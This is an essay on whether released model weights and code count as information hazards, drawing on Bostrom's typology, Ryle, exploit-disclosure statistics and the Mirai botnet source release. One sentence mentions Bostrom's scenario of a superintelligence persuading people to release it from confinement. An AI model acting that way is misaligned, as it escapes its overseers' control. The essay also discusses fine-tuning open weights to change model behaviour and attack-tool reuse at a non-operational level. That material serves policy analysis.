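# Model weights and code as information hazards

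## Information hazards, program code and model weights

An information hazard is a risk that comes from the spread of true information. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in 2011 and sorted such hazards into types. Most of his examples concern things that people read, see or hear about. Artificial intelligence research adds a complication because research groups can publish not only findings but also programs and trained models that anyone with suitable hardware can run. A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training. Together with its architecture, the design that fixes how those numbers combine, they make up the working model. Whether a file of weights fits Bostrom's scheme depends on what his categories cover and on what a developer hands over when it releases a model.

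### Bostrom's definition and his six modes of transfer

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause harm. He excluded false information, such as the mistaken belief that a carcinogenic drug is safe, because many of the ways falsehoods hurt people are obvious. He also excluded speech that does harm simply by being an act, such as a dictator's order to invade, even though the order transmits information.

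Bostrom uses the word "true" broadly in his own examples. A blueprint is not an assertion, and it counts as true only in the sense that it is accurate, so someone who follows it ends up with the thing it depicts. Calling something an information hazard also does not mean that it should not be published. Bostrom did not try to measure how common or serious these harms are, or to weigh them against the benefits of the same information.

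He classified the hazards both by how the information travels and by its effect. The list of effects includes a group for computer systems. The other list has six modes of transfer, three of which matter most for code and weights.

A **data hazard** is a risk that arises from spreading specific data. Bostrom's examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. The danger lies in the detail, which saves the recipient the work of finding it out. (Processor designers use the same phrase for something unrelated.)

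An **idea hazard** is a risk that arises from spreading a general idea, even without what Bostrom calls "a data-rich detailed specification". His example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance "a suitably prepared developer" needs. Sometimes a demonstration is enough to create the hazard, because once people know that a nuclear bomb is possible, someone is more likely to try to build another.

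A **template hazard** is a risk that arises from presenting a pattern that others can copy. Bostrom's formal definition is looser, and refers only to a template that "enables distinctive modes of information transfer". In one of his examples, a competitor may copy the processes or organizational structure that give a firm its advantage, even though nobody wrote them down. In another, a bad role model is a hazard because people shape their personalities by emulating others, sometimes without noticing.

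The other three need only a line each:

- An **attention hazard** arises from drawing notice to a potent idea or piece of data, even one that is already public.
- A **signaling hazard** arises from what an act of communication reveals about the sender, as when serious academics avoid a subject because it attracts crackpots.
- An **evocation hazard** arises from the manner of presentation, since a vivid description can set off mental processes that dry prose leaves alone.

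### What a developer releases

"Releasing a model" can mean several different acts. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted the parts of an AI system into three groups. The first provides access to the model itself, meaning the weights and the ability to query, adapt or examine the model. The second helps outsiders judge the model's risks, through material such as documentation of the training data and evaluation results. The third helps outsiders rebuild the model and consists of the technical paper, the training code, the configuration settings and the measurements logged during training. Solaiman grouped the parts by their most straightforward use and acknowledged that the groups overlap. For example, she lists the original training data under risk analysis, although nobody can replicate a model without them.

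Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, went further into the parts and recorded what access to each one allows. With the technical paper added from Solaiman's list, their guide comes to this:

| Part | What it is | What it lets a recipient do |
|---|---|---|
| Technical paper | An account of how the developer trained the model | Understand the method and attempt something similar |
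| Training code | The program that defines the architecture and adjusts the weights during training | Train a model of the same design from scratch, given data and computing power |
| Training data | The text, images or other material from which the model learned | Study that material; with the architecture and training code, train the model again |
| Inference code | The program that runs the trained model | Generate outputs, given the weights and architecture, and learn how to run the model efficiently |
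| Weights | The final numbers that training produced | Alone, nothing; with the architecture, run or further train the finished model at very low computing cost |

The "nothing" in the last row is easy to overcome. Developers who publish weights usually publish the architecture too, and a recipient who lacks the inference code can replace it. Seger and colleagues observed in 2023 that outside developers could easily write such code or a chatbot could generate it, and that it did not have to match the original. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) makes the same point, with the reservation that very small differences in the rewritten software sometimes determine whether the model works as expected.

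Training code is much less useful without the weights, because the recipient still has to pay for the training. Seger and colleagues estimated that the computing for a frontier model cost 10 to 100 million dollars in 2023. Matching an older model costs far less. By their figures, training GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model of 2020, cost at least 4.6 million dollars at the time, and an equally powerful model was theoretically available for 450,000 dollars by September 2022. Meta published the code for its language model LLaMA but gave the weights only to researchers whom it approved case by case. Within about a week the weights had leaked onto the internet.

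Leaks of this kind are easy because a weights file is small enough to copy and share easily. Its size is roughly the number of weights multiplied by the storage each one takes. Meta's later Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, that makes 810 gigabytes, and rounding each weight to 8 bits halves the total to 405 gigabytes. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) gives the same figures for the memory needed to load the model. Seger and colleagues, writing when most files were smaller, put the usual size below 256 gigabytes and noted that people could share such files without leaving a trace.

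### Open weights and hosted access

Solaiman arranged the ways of releasing a system along a gradient with six levels. The first is the fully closed system, which only its developer can use; her examples include DeepMind's language model Gopher. The second is staged release, which OpenAI used in 2019 when it published its language model GPT-2 in four successively larger sizes over nine months. The third is hosted access, in which the public uses the model through a website or app while it runs on the developer's servers. At the fourth level, customers' programs send requests to the model through an application programming interface (API), and some APIs also let customers train the model further. At the fifth, outsiders can download the model, but the developer holds back other parts, such as the training data. The sixth is the fully open system, with every part available, such as the language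 model GPT-J from the research collective EleutherAI.

The third and fourth levels are both hosted access in the broader sense, since the weights stay on the computers of the developer or another provider and users only send requests and receive outputs. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, which is a weaker condition than being open source. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines an open-source model as one that also comes with other essential components, such as source code, training data and documentation, on terms that let people freely use, study, modify and share it, though experts still disagree about which components are required. The European Open Source AI Index records that Mistral Large 3, which the French company Mistral released in December 2025, has downloadable weights but no information on the training data, no training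 code and no paper.

A developer that moves from hosted access to open weights loses control of the model after release. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a host can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, detect unusual activity, investigate abuse, revoke a user's access, update the safeguards and withdraw the model. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer can do none of this to that copy. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) therefore draws its critical boundary at the point where weights become public, and treats the step as irreversible. Weights can also become public before the developer intends. Stability AI began with hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

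Mistral deliberately moved Mistral Large 4 from API access to downloadable weights in just over three weeks. It opened an API preview on 6 October 2026 and released the weights on 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. The license lets recipients train the model further and use it commercially, but anyone who wants to sell it to others as a hosted service needs a separate agreement. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that Mistral trained the model for three more weeks after the preview, so the public received a slightly different model from the one early users had tried. Mistral presents it as a model that customers can adapt and host themselves. Cornelißen (2026), in *Mistral Large 4*, noted the day after the release that the detailed technical report was still to come, so people could run the model before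 they could read a full account of how Mistral had made it.

People who can download a model may still be unable to run it. Solaiman and colleagues separate release, which makes a part available, from access, which also takes hardware, usable software and money. They calculated that Llama 3.1 405B needs at least eight Nvidia H100 graphics processors even in its 8-bit form. At about 25,000 dollars each, the processors cost about 200,000 dollars, not counting the servers, although a user can rent the equipment instead. Hardware requirements vary a great deal between models. The examples on Mistral Large 4's model card, the information sheet that accompanies the weights, all use eight processors. Meta's open-weight version of Muse Spark has 816 billion weights, of which 42 billion are active at a time, and runs on two Apple desktop computers, according to NDTV's *Meta Releases Open-Weight Muse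 Spark Model For Coding, Agentic Tasks*. Solaiman and colleagues also point out that well-designed interfaces let people without technical training complete technical tasks, with open and closed models alike.

Fine-tuning and distillation also produce new models from old ones. Fine-tuning trains an existing model on new data, which changes its weights. With open weights, anyone who has the equipment can do this unobserved, whereas a host that offers fine-tuning through an API can inspect the data first. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another. It does not require the original's weights, so it is possible even when a model is only available through a host, and developers have tried to forbid it by contract. Meta's license for Llama 2, for example, barred using its outputs to train other large language models. Developers also distill their own models to make smaller ones. DeepSeek,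 a Chinese company, did so with its reasoning model R1, and Solaiman and colleagues note that one of the small versions runs on a personal computer.

### Copied like a document, used like a machine

A weights file resembles the blueprint in Bostrom's definition of a data hazard. People can copy it exactly while the original stays where it was, and the developer cannot recall the copy. But a blueprint is useful only to someone who can read it and build what it shows. Someone with a weights file can load it onto a computer, type a request and get a result without reading its 405 billion numbers or understanding how the model works.

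The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines parameters, which include weights, as numerical components that a model learns from data, and a model as a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks. Parameters combined with their architecture form such a program. Bostrom's modes of transfer describe how information passes from a source to someone who may then act on it, but someone who downloads a model may be able to do what it makes possible without learning anything from the file.

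## Whether harm requires a person who understands

Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers information that may cause harm and information that enables someone to cause it, and it doesn't mention understanding in either case. His examples do involve understanding, which partly supports the interpretation that his typology assumes a person who takes in information and then acts on it. Under that interpretation, the typology would exclude a weights file, which people can use without reading.

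### Experts, viewers and imitators

Nearly all of Bostrom's examples of information that equips someone to do harm depend on expertise. The idea of a fission bomb may be enough, but only for a suitably prepared developer, because "the details can be figured out". A blueprint leaves less to work out but still needs a skilled reader. Bostrom makes this dependence explicit in discussing ideologies, where he writes that the idea of a nuclear bomb is a hazard only in combination with a larger set of beliefs, such as the beliefs about physics and technology that a builder needs. The point at which a person must understand information before being able to act on it can be called the comprehension step.

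Understanding matters much less when information harms the person who receives it. Bostrom's clearest case is a cartoon broadcast in Japan in 1997, in which an explosion with a strobe effect caused mild symptoms in 5 to 10 percent of viewers, some possibly through mass hysteria, and sent 685 children to hospital. In another case, people who saw a wheel of fortune stop at a high number gave higher estimates of how many countries Africa has. They understood the number but did not need to know that it was influencing them. A bad role model, one of his template hazards, works in a similar way.

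These cases are not much like a person using a model against somebody else, because the cartoon hurt its own viewers and the role model shapes the imitator. The firm that copies a rival's organizational structure is a closer match. It gains a capability, but because the information is implicit, it may not know which features of the structure produce the advantage. Bostrom does not discuss that possibility.

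### Computers as recipients

In Section 7 of his paper, Bostrom also considers recipients that are not people, since computers and networks process and spread information too. He defines an **information system hazard** as the risk that some informational input or interaction between systems will adversely affect the behavior of a nonhuman information system. This includes computer viruses but not a laptop breaking when its owner drops it, because the cause is physical.

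Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of information infrastructure hazard. An **information infrastructure failure hazard** is the risk that a system will malfunction, by accident or through an attack, and harm its users or other people. An **information infrastructure misuse hazard** is the risk that a system will serve a harmful purpose while "functioning according to specifications". His example of misuse is a government database that holds vast amounts of information about citizens. Even people who trust the government that builds it may worry about a later government that inherits it. He has the same concern about companies such as Google, whose records of searches and emails would be useful to a twenty-first-century Stalin.

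The misuse hazard comes close to describing open weights, since the system does what its designers built it to do and the person who turns it to a harmful end need not know how it works. However, Bostrom had in mind a large system with an operator, where the danger lay in the records it held. He did not discuss strangers making their own copies of the whole system, which is what happens when a developer publishes weights. The category also fits poorly under information system hazards, which he defines as involving an input that disturbs a system's behavior, because misusing the database does not disturb it.

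Bostrom lists AI hazards separately. He defines an **artificial intelligence hazard** as a computer-related risk in which the threat comes mainly from a program's cognitive sophistication rather than from any machinery it controls. He was thinking of a system that is dangerous through its own agency, such as a superintelligence that persuades people to release it from confinement, and he expected that only a very advanced system could pose such a threat. A person who downloads a chatbot and uses it for fraud poses a different problem.

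He usually keeps AI hazards out of the class of information system hazards. One exception is a computer virus that infects an AI's operating system. He explains in a footnote that even the human brain is an information system in some sense, and that the risks from intelligence are too varied for a single category to be useful. His typology treats AI like any other dangerous technology.

Such technologies fall under Bostrom's category of **development hazard**, the risk that progress in a field of knowledge will increase technological, organizational or economic capabilities and lead to bad consequences. His main example is nuclear physics. A development hazard does not depend on an existing rivalry. Bostrom calls the risk an enemy hazard if a technology threatens us by strengthening a particular enemy, and a development hazard if it lends itself to abuse by many individuals, groups or states.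 By that test, a hostile state's theft of an American developer's weights, a scenario in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), would be an enemy hazard for the United States. Publishing the same weights would pose a development hazard, and perhaps an enemy hazard too.

A development hazard does not require the people involved to understand the technology either. In one of Bostrom's examples, medical progress contributes to overpopulation by lowering infant mortality, and parents may add to the problem without knowing any medicine. But the category is so broad that it applies equally to a model kept on its developer's servers and one that anyone can download, so it gives little help in deciding whether to release a model.

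Bostrom's exclusion of speech acts such as the dictator's order does not apply to code and weights, even though a program is also a set of commands. The order takes effect because the people who hear it understand it and accept the dictator's authority. Publishing a program or a model has no comparable effect until someone runs it, and the harm depends on what a recipient does with the file, as it does with a blueprint.

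### What instructions cannot pass on

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle offered a reason why a document leaves its reader so much to do. In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946), he distinguished knowing facts from knowing how to do something, and argued that nobody can acquire an ability just by accumulating facts. In his example, a clever chess player tells a poor one every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The poor player memorizes them all but still plays badly, because he cannot tell which maxim suits the position or how to follow it. Another maxim about when to use the others would not help, because he would have to apply that one intelligently too, and so on without end.

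Ryle thought written rules were useful mainly to people still learning, and he called them "banisters for toddlers". People acquire skills by practicing, with examples to follow and someone to correct them. He also distinguished the "museum-possession" of knowledge from its "workshop-possession". Someone may be able to recite a list of road distances but not use it to work out how far apart two of the towns are.

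Philosophers disagree about the distinction between knowing how and knowing that. Paul Snowdon's address *Knowing How and Knowing That*, which reuses Ryle's title, questions whether these are two types of knowledge. Recent writers have misappropriated Ryle's work, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*. The route from a publication to harm depends only on the more modest point that a person can have complete instructions and still be unable to carry them out.

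A program removes that obstacle for the tasks it performs, because the computer carries out the instructions. Ryle's contrast between drill and training helps show how a trained model differs from an ordinary program. Drill produces performances that someone can repeat perfectly without using intelligence, like a circus seal's tricks. Training produces people who can judge and correct their own work. An ordinary program is like a drilled performance because it repeats what its author specified. A language model can respond usefully to requests its developer never anticipated, which is closer to what Ryle expected of training, whether or not the model understands anything.

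Ryle believed that people could not simply impart skills to one another and had to instill them over time. But a developer can pass on a trained model by copying a file, and the recipient can then use an ability without having learned it.

### The steps from release to harm

Someone who sets out to do harm with published material must obtain it, understand it, learn to use it, gather any materials the task requires, and act. The table shows what typically remains of each step for four kinds of material.

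| Step | General idea | Blueprint | Program | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain the material | Easy; a sentence may be enough | Easy once public | Easy once public | Easy once public, although the file may be very large |
| Understand it | Necessary; the reader must also work out the details | Necessary, but the design work is done | Unnecessary beyond knowing how to run it | Unnecessary for running the model; necessary again if the output is advice |
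| Acquire skill | Necessary | Necessary | Largely unnecessary for the task the program performs | Largely unnecessary if the output is the end product; necessary for physical work |
| Obtain materials | Necessary | Necessary | A computer | Hardware that can run the model, plus materials for any physical work |
| Act | Necessary | Necessary | Run the program and choose how to use it | Run the model and choose how to use its output |

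The last row of the table always applies, since someone must still decide to do harm. Recipients of weights also avoid the cost of training, which the table leaves out. *AI Emergency Preparedness* quotes Nevo and colleagues, who count processed data and improvements to algorithms in that cost as well as computing.

*Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) adapts Bostrom's list of information hazards, basing its version on the user's skill. It adds a **product hazard**, which arises when research produces software that people can use directly for harm. This mainly increases misuse by people with minimal technical ability or weak motives, such as those who break into computers with programs they could not write. A data hazard, in this version, helps adversaries who have some technical ability but no access to high-quality researchers. The paper puts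 models and code for harmful software in this group, alongside easy nuclear blueprints.

That placement made sense when running a model usually took some expertise, but it depends on the available tools as much as on the model. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe how people with the right skills could generate fairly realistic images of faces for well over a year before websites let anyone do it. The images then fitted easily into the existing business of creating fake accounts. By their definitions, adding an interface can turn a data hazard into a product hazard without changing the weights.

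Something similar can happen to information that is not a program, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence. Bostrom noted that several dangerous genomes were already public, and that this became more worrying as machines for synthesizing DNA improved and spread. These machines could take over part of the work that had needed a specialist. Whether someone must understand a file to cause harm with it therefore depends partly on what machines can do with it.

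Ovadya and Whittlestone trace a longer path than these five steps. An adversary must first know of a capability and believe that it will help, and will later keep using it only if the return seems worth the effort. Face2Face, a technique for altering a person's facial expressions in video in real time, had existed for three years when they wrote, but nobody had turned it into an easy-to-use product. They thought this made harmful use "vastly less likely". Publication alone is evidently not enough for harmful use when the remaining steps are hard.

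For a model, the difficulty of those steps depends on the kind of output. A scammer who clones a voice does not need to understand speech synthesis, because the recording itself deceives the victim. Someone who asks a model how to do something in a laboratory or workshop gets an explanation and, as with any document, must understand it, acquire the skill and find the materials.

*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023), a study of whether open models could help people obtain pandemic agents, treated the explanations as the hazard. It withheld detailed chat logs, chose the published responses carefully, and defined information hazards as information that someone could use to cause significant harm and that "is not readily available elsewhere". That policy concerned text that a person would read. A model can also answer follow-up questions,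 so it may make understanding easier without making it unnecessary. Uplift studies measure the effect of such help by comparing what people achieve with and without a tool.

Some uses of weights still require expertise, such as further training to change what a model will do, but not every user needs it, because one skilled person can modify a model and share the result. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes that assessors judge an open-weight model by the capability that a well-resourced actor could extract through fine-tuning, not by the model as released. It also proposes a lower threshold of as-released capability for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because more people can modify the weights and the conditions of use vary more.

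### Whether weights can be true

Bostrom's definition also requires the information to be true, and a weights file contains no claims. The 2019 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* separates factual information, which describes a situation, from instructional information, which helps to bring one about. The entry gives a program's digital files as a typical case of instructional information and holds that software cannot be true or false. Ryle made the same point about recipes, which nobody can affirm or deny. Weights are even less like statements, because a cook can read and follow a step in a recipe, but nobody can follow a single number from a weights file.

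One way to keep the condition is to restate instructions as facts. The Informational Turn's blog post *Information and Truth* restates a list of directions as the claim that traveling a certain way will get someone from A to B. If the directions are wrong, the claim is false. A program can likewise be restated as the claim that running it will produce a certain result. This works less well for weights. A reader can check directions against their destination, but a general-purpose model has no single result that would make its weights true or false.

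One of Bostrom's examples suggests another way to apply the condition that the information be true. Bob believes that a certain scripture is literally true and will do whatever it commands, but he doesn't know that it contains a command to drink sea water. The command is presumably mistaken, but telling Bob about it is still an information hazard because it is true that the scripture contains it. Similarly, it is true that a certain model has the weights in the file, so any accurate copy meets the condition, whatever the model does. Applied this way, the condition excludes little more than corrupted or mislabeled files.

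Some philosophers would drop the requirement that information be true. Scarantino and Piccinini argue in *Information Without Truth* that the main notions of information in cognitive science and computer science allow information to be false. Fred Dretske held that information must be true, and compared false information to rubber ducks, which are not a kind of duck. The dispute has little bearing on weights because both sides are discussing information about some state of affairs, and it is unclear whether a weights file is about anything.

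Bostrom's definition covers only true information, so it excludes a fake recording of someone's voice, which does harm as a falsehood. The model weights that produced the recording can still be an information hazard because they enabled someone to cause the harm, provided that they count as true information in the loose sense of being an accurate copy.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines information as well-formed, meaningful data, and does not require that anyone be able to understand it. Egyptian hieroglyphs were information even before the discovery of the Rosetta Stone made them readable. The comparison with weights is imperfect, because scribes meant something by the hieroglyphs and no one chose the individual weights to mean anything. The encyclopedia also describes environmental information, which consists of correlations such as the one between a tree's rings and its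 age. A sunflower or a photocell can use such correlations without processing any meaning, and a computer running a model uses the weights in a roughly similar way.

### How far the claim holds

In Bostrom's typology, the main examples of information that equips someone to do harm depend on a reader who understands it. His definition does not, and neither do the hazards in which information acts on a viewer, an imitator or a computer. He did not describe a person who does harm with a published artifact (a research output that does something when run) while understanding neither the artifact nor the task. The example of someone misusing a database is similar, but nobody has published the system in that example. Someone who uses a model for advice on physical work still has to understand the advice, though only after running the model.

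## Released programs that work for people who could not write them

People were attacking computers with programs they could not have written long before anyone published the weights of a language model. Security specialists call these people **script kiddies**. *Attributing Hacks* (2016), a statistical study of hacked websites, describes how they usually get the programs. A highly skilled hacker finds a way into a certain kind of website and keeps it private while there are plenty of vulnerable sites. When these start to run out, the hacker sells the method or publishes it to gain a reputation. The method is then added to ready-made kits, which script kiddies use against the remaining sites, often causing a second wave of infections.

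The paper gives this account as background and does not test it, but other researchers have measured parts of the process.

### Descriptions, demonstrations and attack tools

A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not intend. People who find one can publish it in several forms, some of which leave an attacker with more work than others.

- An **advisory** describes the flaw, including which products it affects and how serious it is. Most publicly known flaws also have an identifier in an international catalog, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list. An attacker who reads an advisory still has to work out how to use the flaw and write a program to do it.
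- A **proof of concept** is code that demonstrates the flaw. It may work only under test conditions, so an attacker may have to adapt it.
- A **working attack tool** carries out the attack for its user. Some are part of frameworks such as Metasploit, which offer many exploits through one interface and which professional security testers also use.

The term "exploit code" covers both proofs of concept and working tools. An advisory needs a skilled reader, as a blueprint does. A working tool is a product hazard in Ovadya and Whittlestone's sense, because people can use it directly for harm. (A printable gun file comes close to being one, since the printer follows the instructions.)

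Public exploits can appear soon after a flaw is published. In *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines*, Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2020) found public exploits for only 3,164 of 75,807 vulnerabilities. Half of those exploits appeared within two days of the flaw's publication, but some came much later, which raised the average to 91 days. According to *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026), most public exploits since 2018 have appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the gap between a flaw's publication and its exploit has narrowed each year.

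Even a repair can reveal a flaw, because a skilled reader can compare the code before and after. *PoCEvolve* (2026) examined 26,803 flaws with a repair on GitHub. For 97.1 percent of them, the repair came before the flaw's official publication, by a median of 18 days.

Security researchers have long argued over how much to publish about a flaw and when. Supporters of full disclosure want to release everything, including exploit code, because this proves that the flaw is real and lets administrators protect their systems without waiting for the vendor. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor first and withholds the details until the vendor has had time to produce a patch. In *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 6*, the Cyentia Institute, a data research firm, found that organizations took about a month after a patch came out to fix half of their affected machines, and about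 five months to fix 80 percent. In 2021 Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws, began waiting an extra 30 days before publishing full details so that users had time to install the patch.

### Attacks after exploit code appears

The first volume of the Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction*, from 2018, found that attackers were seven times as likely to exploit a flaw against real targets if exploit code existed. Detections of attacks rose fivefold when the code came out. The security company Kenna commissioned the Cyentia reports and supplied much of the data.

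*Prioritization to Prediction Volume 7* (2021) covered almost 60,000 flaws published from 2017 to 2020, using repair records from nearly 500 organizations and attack detections from the security company Fortinet and others. Exploit code existed for 6.5 percent of the flaws, attackers had exploited 3.7 percent, and 1.3 percent fell into both groups. Attackers had therefore exploited about one in five of the flaws with exploit code, compared with about one in 39 of the rest. But about two thirds of the flaws they exploited had no known public exploit code. Exploited flaws with public code had nearly 15 times as much recorded attack activity as those without it, and the activity reached six times as many organizations.

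Volume 7 also found that exploitation came an average of 98 days earlier when exploit code appeared before the patch. Volume 6, which studied 473 exploited flaws from 2019, had put the difference at 47 days. Cyentia attributed the increase to Volume 7's longer follow-up, since the gap between the two groups widened over time.

Cyentia then tested two ways in which early exploit code might have helped defenders:

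- Early code might have prompted faster repairs. In fact, organizations took 63 days on average to fix flaws when the exploit came first and 53 days when the patch did.
- It might have helped security firms write detection rules sooner, so that they noticed attacks that were already happening. For 17 percent of flaws, someone detected an attack on the first day of a new rule, but that day accounted for less than 0.2 percent of all recorded activity. Rules also tended to appear sooner when the patch came first.

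Cyentia rejected both explanations and concluded that publishing exploits before patches, and perhaps publishing them at all, helps attackers more than defenders.

### Correlation and cause

Cyentia's tests are good evidence against those two benefits, but they do not show that the code caused the extra attacks. Exploit writers and attackers may prefer the same flaws. *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (2025) found proofs of concept for 43.8 percent of code-injection flaws but 10.3 percent of out-of-bounds reads, a type of memory error. The types most often covered were easy to exploit and had severe consequences, which also attracts attackers. Volume 7 partly allowed for this by comparing only flaws that let an attacker run code remotely, and the difference in activity grew to nearly thirtyfold. The popularity of the affected software could still explain some of that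 difference.

*Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) estimated the effects of several characteristics of software flaws at once. Flaws with a published proof of concept had odds of exploitation about 4.5 times as high as flaws without one, and flaws with an exploit built into an attack framework had odds about 7.4 times as high. The difference between the two is consistent with finished tools helping attackers more than demonstrations do. But flaws in Microsoft products had odds about 11.5 times as high, which the study attributed partly to how widely people use the company's software. Other differences between flaws that attract exploit writers and flaws that don't could also help explain the higher odds.

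Another problem with the 98-day figure is that Cyentia counted time from the release of the patch, and flaws whose exploits appear before the patch will include many with slow patches. If a vendor takes three extra months to release a patch, attacks that begin on the same date will be counted as starting three months earlier. The real effect of early exploit code may therefore be smaller than 98 days. Sensors that recognize published exploits may also detect attacks using them more easily than other attacks.

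Recorded exploitation dates can be wrong. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, found that one of their data collectors had recorded the publication of exploits as exploitation. The error affected 40 percent of the exploitation dates in their first measurement, and it would make code and attacks appear to arrive together. They also summarize an earlier study by Bilge and Dumitraş of 18 flaws that attackers were using before disclosure. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. Descriptions, patches and exploit code often come out close together, so it is hard to tell which of them attackers are using.

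Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, came closer to a natural experiment. In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, the AI company Anthropic gave selected large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. Mosk compared changes in the number of flaws disclosed by firms with and without access. The Glasswing firms' disclosures more than doubled relative to those of Chinese technology firms.

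For attacks, the more useful comparison was with 26 large firms outside China, because security firms detect attacks on their products about as quickly as attacks on Glasswing products. Exploit code kept pace with disclosure, so the number of Glasswing flaws with public code rose by about two thirds. The number that attackers exploited within three months of publication did not change significantly, at about 6.5 a month. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the flaws with the best expected return.

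So more public exploit code does not necessarily lead to more attacks, at least in the first few months and when vendors are finding and fixing the flaws themselves. Mosk's estimates rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change, and only 13 firms had access. The study also didn't vary whether researchers published exploit code for a given flaw, so it doesn't contradict Cyentia's findings on code released before a patch. Early code probably helps attackers, but nobody has reliably measured by how much.

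### The Mirai source code

Mirai was a complete attack program that people used to take over internet-connected devices, mainly security cameras, video recorders and home routers, and make them flood websites with traffic. A network of infected devices under one controller is called a botnet. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) traced Mirai from August 2016 to February 2017. It infected about 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours, and in September 2016 it attacked the blog Krebs on Security with more than 600 gigabits of traffic per second.

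On 30 September 2016, Mirai's author published the source code on a hacking forum. The release included the program that ran on infected devices and the software for spreading and controlling it. Someone who used the code still needed servers but did not have to design a botnet.

Antonakakis and colleagues monitored 4.7 million internet addresses for Mirai's scanning traffic and set up decoy devices to collect copies of the software. The 1,028 distinct samples they collected contained 48 different lists of default passwords. They sorted the control servers into 33 clusters that shared no infrastructure. They could not tie each cluster to a different operator, but the separation suggests that several groups were active. The clusters competed, and 47 of the 484 control servers were targets of Mirai attacks.

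The results also suggest that operators needed to change little in the released code. Cluster 6 received the most domain-name lookups at a large American internet provider, a rough sign of its size, but its samples showed no development of the code over time. Three weeks after the release, it attacked Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and disrupted access to Amazon, Netflix and Twitter. Cluster 23 added new passwords rapidly but ranked only 19th of the 33 clusters. Nobody knows how skilled the people behind cluster 6 were, but their success did not depend on improving the program.

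The release increased the number of botnets more clearly than the number of infections. Mirai already controlled between 200,000 and 300,000 devices in September, before the code came out. The total peaked at 600,000 in late November, after a variant began using a flaw in home routers, and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February. Researchers found only 24 distinct samples from the weeks before the release, but that count is hard to compare with later ones because the decoys did not begin collecting until November. Other botnet source code was also available before Mirai's release. *Mirai Beyond the Aftermath* (Joven, 2018) lists four earlier leaks, the first in 2008.

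People were still reusing Mirai two years later. *Hacker creates seven new variants of the Mirai botnet*, by the security company Avast, describes inexperienced hackers who made minor changes to the code, built botnets with it and sometimes rented them out. In July 2018 an anonymous Twitter user released the code of seven variants, and Avast found that they differed little from the original. Counting variants can exaggerate the number of people involved, though. According to SecurityWeek, Fortinet concluded that one author wrote four later botnets, Wicked, Sora, Owari and Omni.

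Customers who rent a botnet do not need to run the program themselves. Antonakakis and colleagues recorded 15,194 attacks on 5,046 targets, many of them game servers, and thought the mix of targets resembled that of services that carry out such attacks for a fee.

### The defenders' case for public tools

Defenders use exploit code too. A security team can run it against its own systems to see whether a patch works, and researchers can study it to learn how to recognize attacks. Supporters of publication add that capable attackers often have the code already, so keeping it private mainly leaves defenders uninformed.

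Mirai provides some evidence that publishing malicious code can help researchers. Antonakakis and colleagues used the released source code to work out how the botnet operated and to develop their measurements, and they identified new samples by searching for strings from the original code. Without the release, they would have taken longer to understand Mirai and might have missed some variants. But the release also led to most of the variants they were studying, so part of the benefit was in tracking a problem that publication had made larger.

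*Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) found a more direct use for proofs of concept, turning them automatically into rules for detecting attacks. Of the 45 flaws in its evaluation, 37 had a published detection rule of the relevant kind. For 33 of those, a Python proof of concept was public a median of 22 days before the first rule. Defenders could have used the code to write rules sooner, but attackers had access to it during the same period. Cyentia found that detection rules generally came out more slowly when the exploit preceded the patch, so defenders had not usually been taking advantage of early code.

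Exploit code is also a warning that a flaw may be attacked. Attackers ignore most flaws, and organizations cannot fix everything at once, so Cyentia advises them to track new exploits and first repair the flaws those exploits use. This advice is useful whether the code causes the attacks or only predicts them.

These benefits depend on whether defenders can act. Many owners of devices infected with Mirai had no easy way to update them and may not have known about the infection. Deutsche Telekom could update its customers' routers remotely, and it patched them quickly after the November attack. The case for publishing a tool is strongest when a patch already exists and people can install it.

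### Code that trains models and code that gives them tools

Someone who downloads exploit code needs a target with the right flaw, and the code works on fewer targets as people install the patch. AI code has different requirements, which vary with what the code does.

Training code needs data and a great deal of computing power, so someone who cannot write it gains very little from a copy. Organizations that can afford to train a frontier model can usually hire people to write their own, so published code mainly saves them time and reveals design choices. It becomes more useful to smaller groups as the cost of matching older models falls, and no patch can make it stop working. Fine-tuning code is much cheaper to use because it starts from weights that someone else has already trained.

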